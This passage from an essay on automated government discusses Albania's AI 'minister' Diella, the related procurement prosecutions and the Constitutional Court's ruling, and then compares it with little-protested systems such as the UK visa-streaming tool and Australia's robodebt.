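Automation should cause the least conflict when nearly everyone shares the goal. Few Albanians would defend corruption in government contracts. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an avatar called Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that the president's decree approving the cabinet didn't list Diella as a member. That decree and an earlier one made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. News reports disagree about when the president signed them, but coverage of the later court case dates them September 12 and 15.

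Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Enio Kaso, who helped design it, told WBUR that officials planned to use it to draft contract terms, evaluate the criteria for bidders and estimate price limits, and that any human who accepted its suggestions would remain responsible (*The world has its first AI government official*, 2025). According to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026), Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026, and an IT expert she interviewed saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Livermore's cautious defense of letting Diella choose suppliers was therefore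 about a role that had only been announced, and the fight over Diella has so far been about a minister that mainly answers questions and issues certificates.

When Rama played a speech by the avatar Diella in parliament on September 18, opposition deputies shouted, banged on their desks and walked out. They also disputed the legitimacy of that May's elections. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction, so that "the opposition found itself debating an avatar" instead of the government's legitimacy or program. If Fuga is right, Diella shifted the political argument to a subject that suited the government better. Counting protests would miss this effect, because people may argue just as loudly about something less important.

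In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors took action against the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which had built Diella, and a court placed its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect the two officials of favoring certain companies through unlawful tender criteria, and accuse two businessmen of intimidating rival bidders into dropping their appeals (*Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*). Prosecutors have seized assets worth about €40 million. Police arrested one of the businessmen, Ergys Agasi, on August 26, 2026, according to the Tirana Times (2026). Rama has defended the agency and said there was a rush to arrest Karçanaj (BalkanWeb, *The decision on the ball is expected*).

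These are accusations, and they don't concern Diella's own operation, but they show why agreeing on clean procurement leaves so much undecided. Suppose a tender for road repairs is open only to firms that have already built three tunnels. An honest evaluation could still pick the one firm the rule was written to favor. A program that reviewed the criteria could help catch this, but officials would still choose its data and decide which of its suggestions to accept.

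The opposition also went to court. Thirty-nine Democratic Party deputies argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry. The Constitutional Court dismissed their case on October 8, 2026, without ruling on the merits, and published its reasons on November 9. As 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains, the court held that it couldn't review the decrees in the abstract because they addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rules. It also held that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers.

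The court nevertheless described Diella as a platform with no legal personality, and said that using a technological tool can't create, extend or transfer a public power. The official who holds the power stays accountable for how the tool is used. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wants a clear legal basis for AI in government, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella one was more than a matter of image.

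According to the majority, Albania has never had an AI minister. That is reassuring about who holds power, but it took more than a year to establish, and Rama benefited from the title in the meantime.

### The systems nobody protested

A defender of AI rule could cite these cases, because the public overturned the results within days or weeks even though officials in Boston and England had presented them as the work of experts. Automation may even have made protest easier. If teachers in England had awarded the grades by themselves, a harsh teacher's students might never have known that others had been graded more leniently. Instead, hundreds of thousands of students received results from a single formula on the same morning, along with a national figure for how many grades it had lowered.

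A critic can reply that these losers were unusually well placed to object. Boston's parents could look up their school's new start time, and many of England's disappointed students had articulate families and a university place at stake. The exam formula lasted four days after results came out, but from 2015 to August 2020 the British Home Office used a program that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. It dropped the program after campaigners sued. Most of the people affected lived abroad, had no vote in Britain and didn't know which color they had been given.

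Australia's "robodebt" program also lasted for years, from 2015 to 2019. The government used averaged income figures to allege that welfare recipients had been overpaid, and unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The letters went to households individually, so someone who received one could easily think she had made a mistake. Many people complained, but it took court cases to stop the program.

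These comparisons suggest that conflict returns quickly when people can see a loss, know that others share it and have the means to organize. But there are only a few cases, and all of them became famous because somebody eventually protested or sued. Amsterdam's welfare model is well known partly because the city let journalists examine it. Suppose that 200 automated government systems settle questions on which citizens disagree, and that 20 of them provoke a protest. Someone who follows the news will hear about the 20 and may conclude that automation always leads to conflict, but the objection is about the other 180, which settle disputed questions without a protest.

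Systematic studies have only partly filled this gap. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues examined 61 systems that governments in several countries had paused or canceled. Agencies often dropped a system because they doubted that it worked. Protests, lawsuits and press investigations contributed to many other cases. This sample is better evidence than a handful of scandals because it includes systems that failed without much publicity, but it can't show how many disputed systems are still running. The US government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in federal agencies, most of them little known to the public.

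Nobody seems to have checked a complete list like that one to see which systems settle disputed questions, which of those the affected people know about, and which have drawn complaints. If most of the systems that drew no complaints resembled Boston's bus routes, critics would have little to worry about, but if many resembled the visa program, the famous protests would be poor evidence that politics survives automation. Even this check might not settle the matter, because people also put up with many decisions by human officials without complaining. A researcher would have to compare automated offices with similar ones that still rely on clerks, and count how often the people affected by each find out about a decision, challenge it and get the rule changed.
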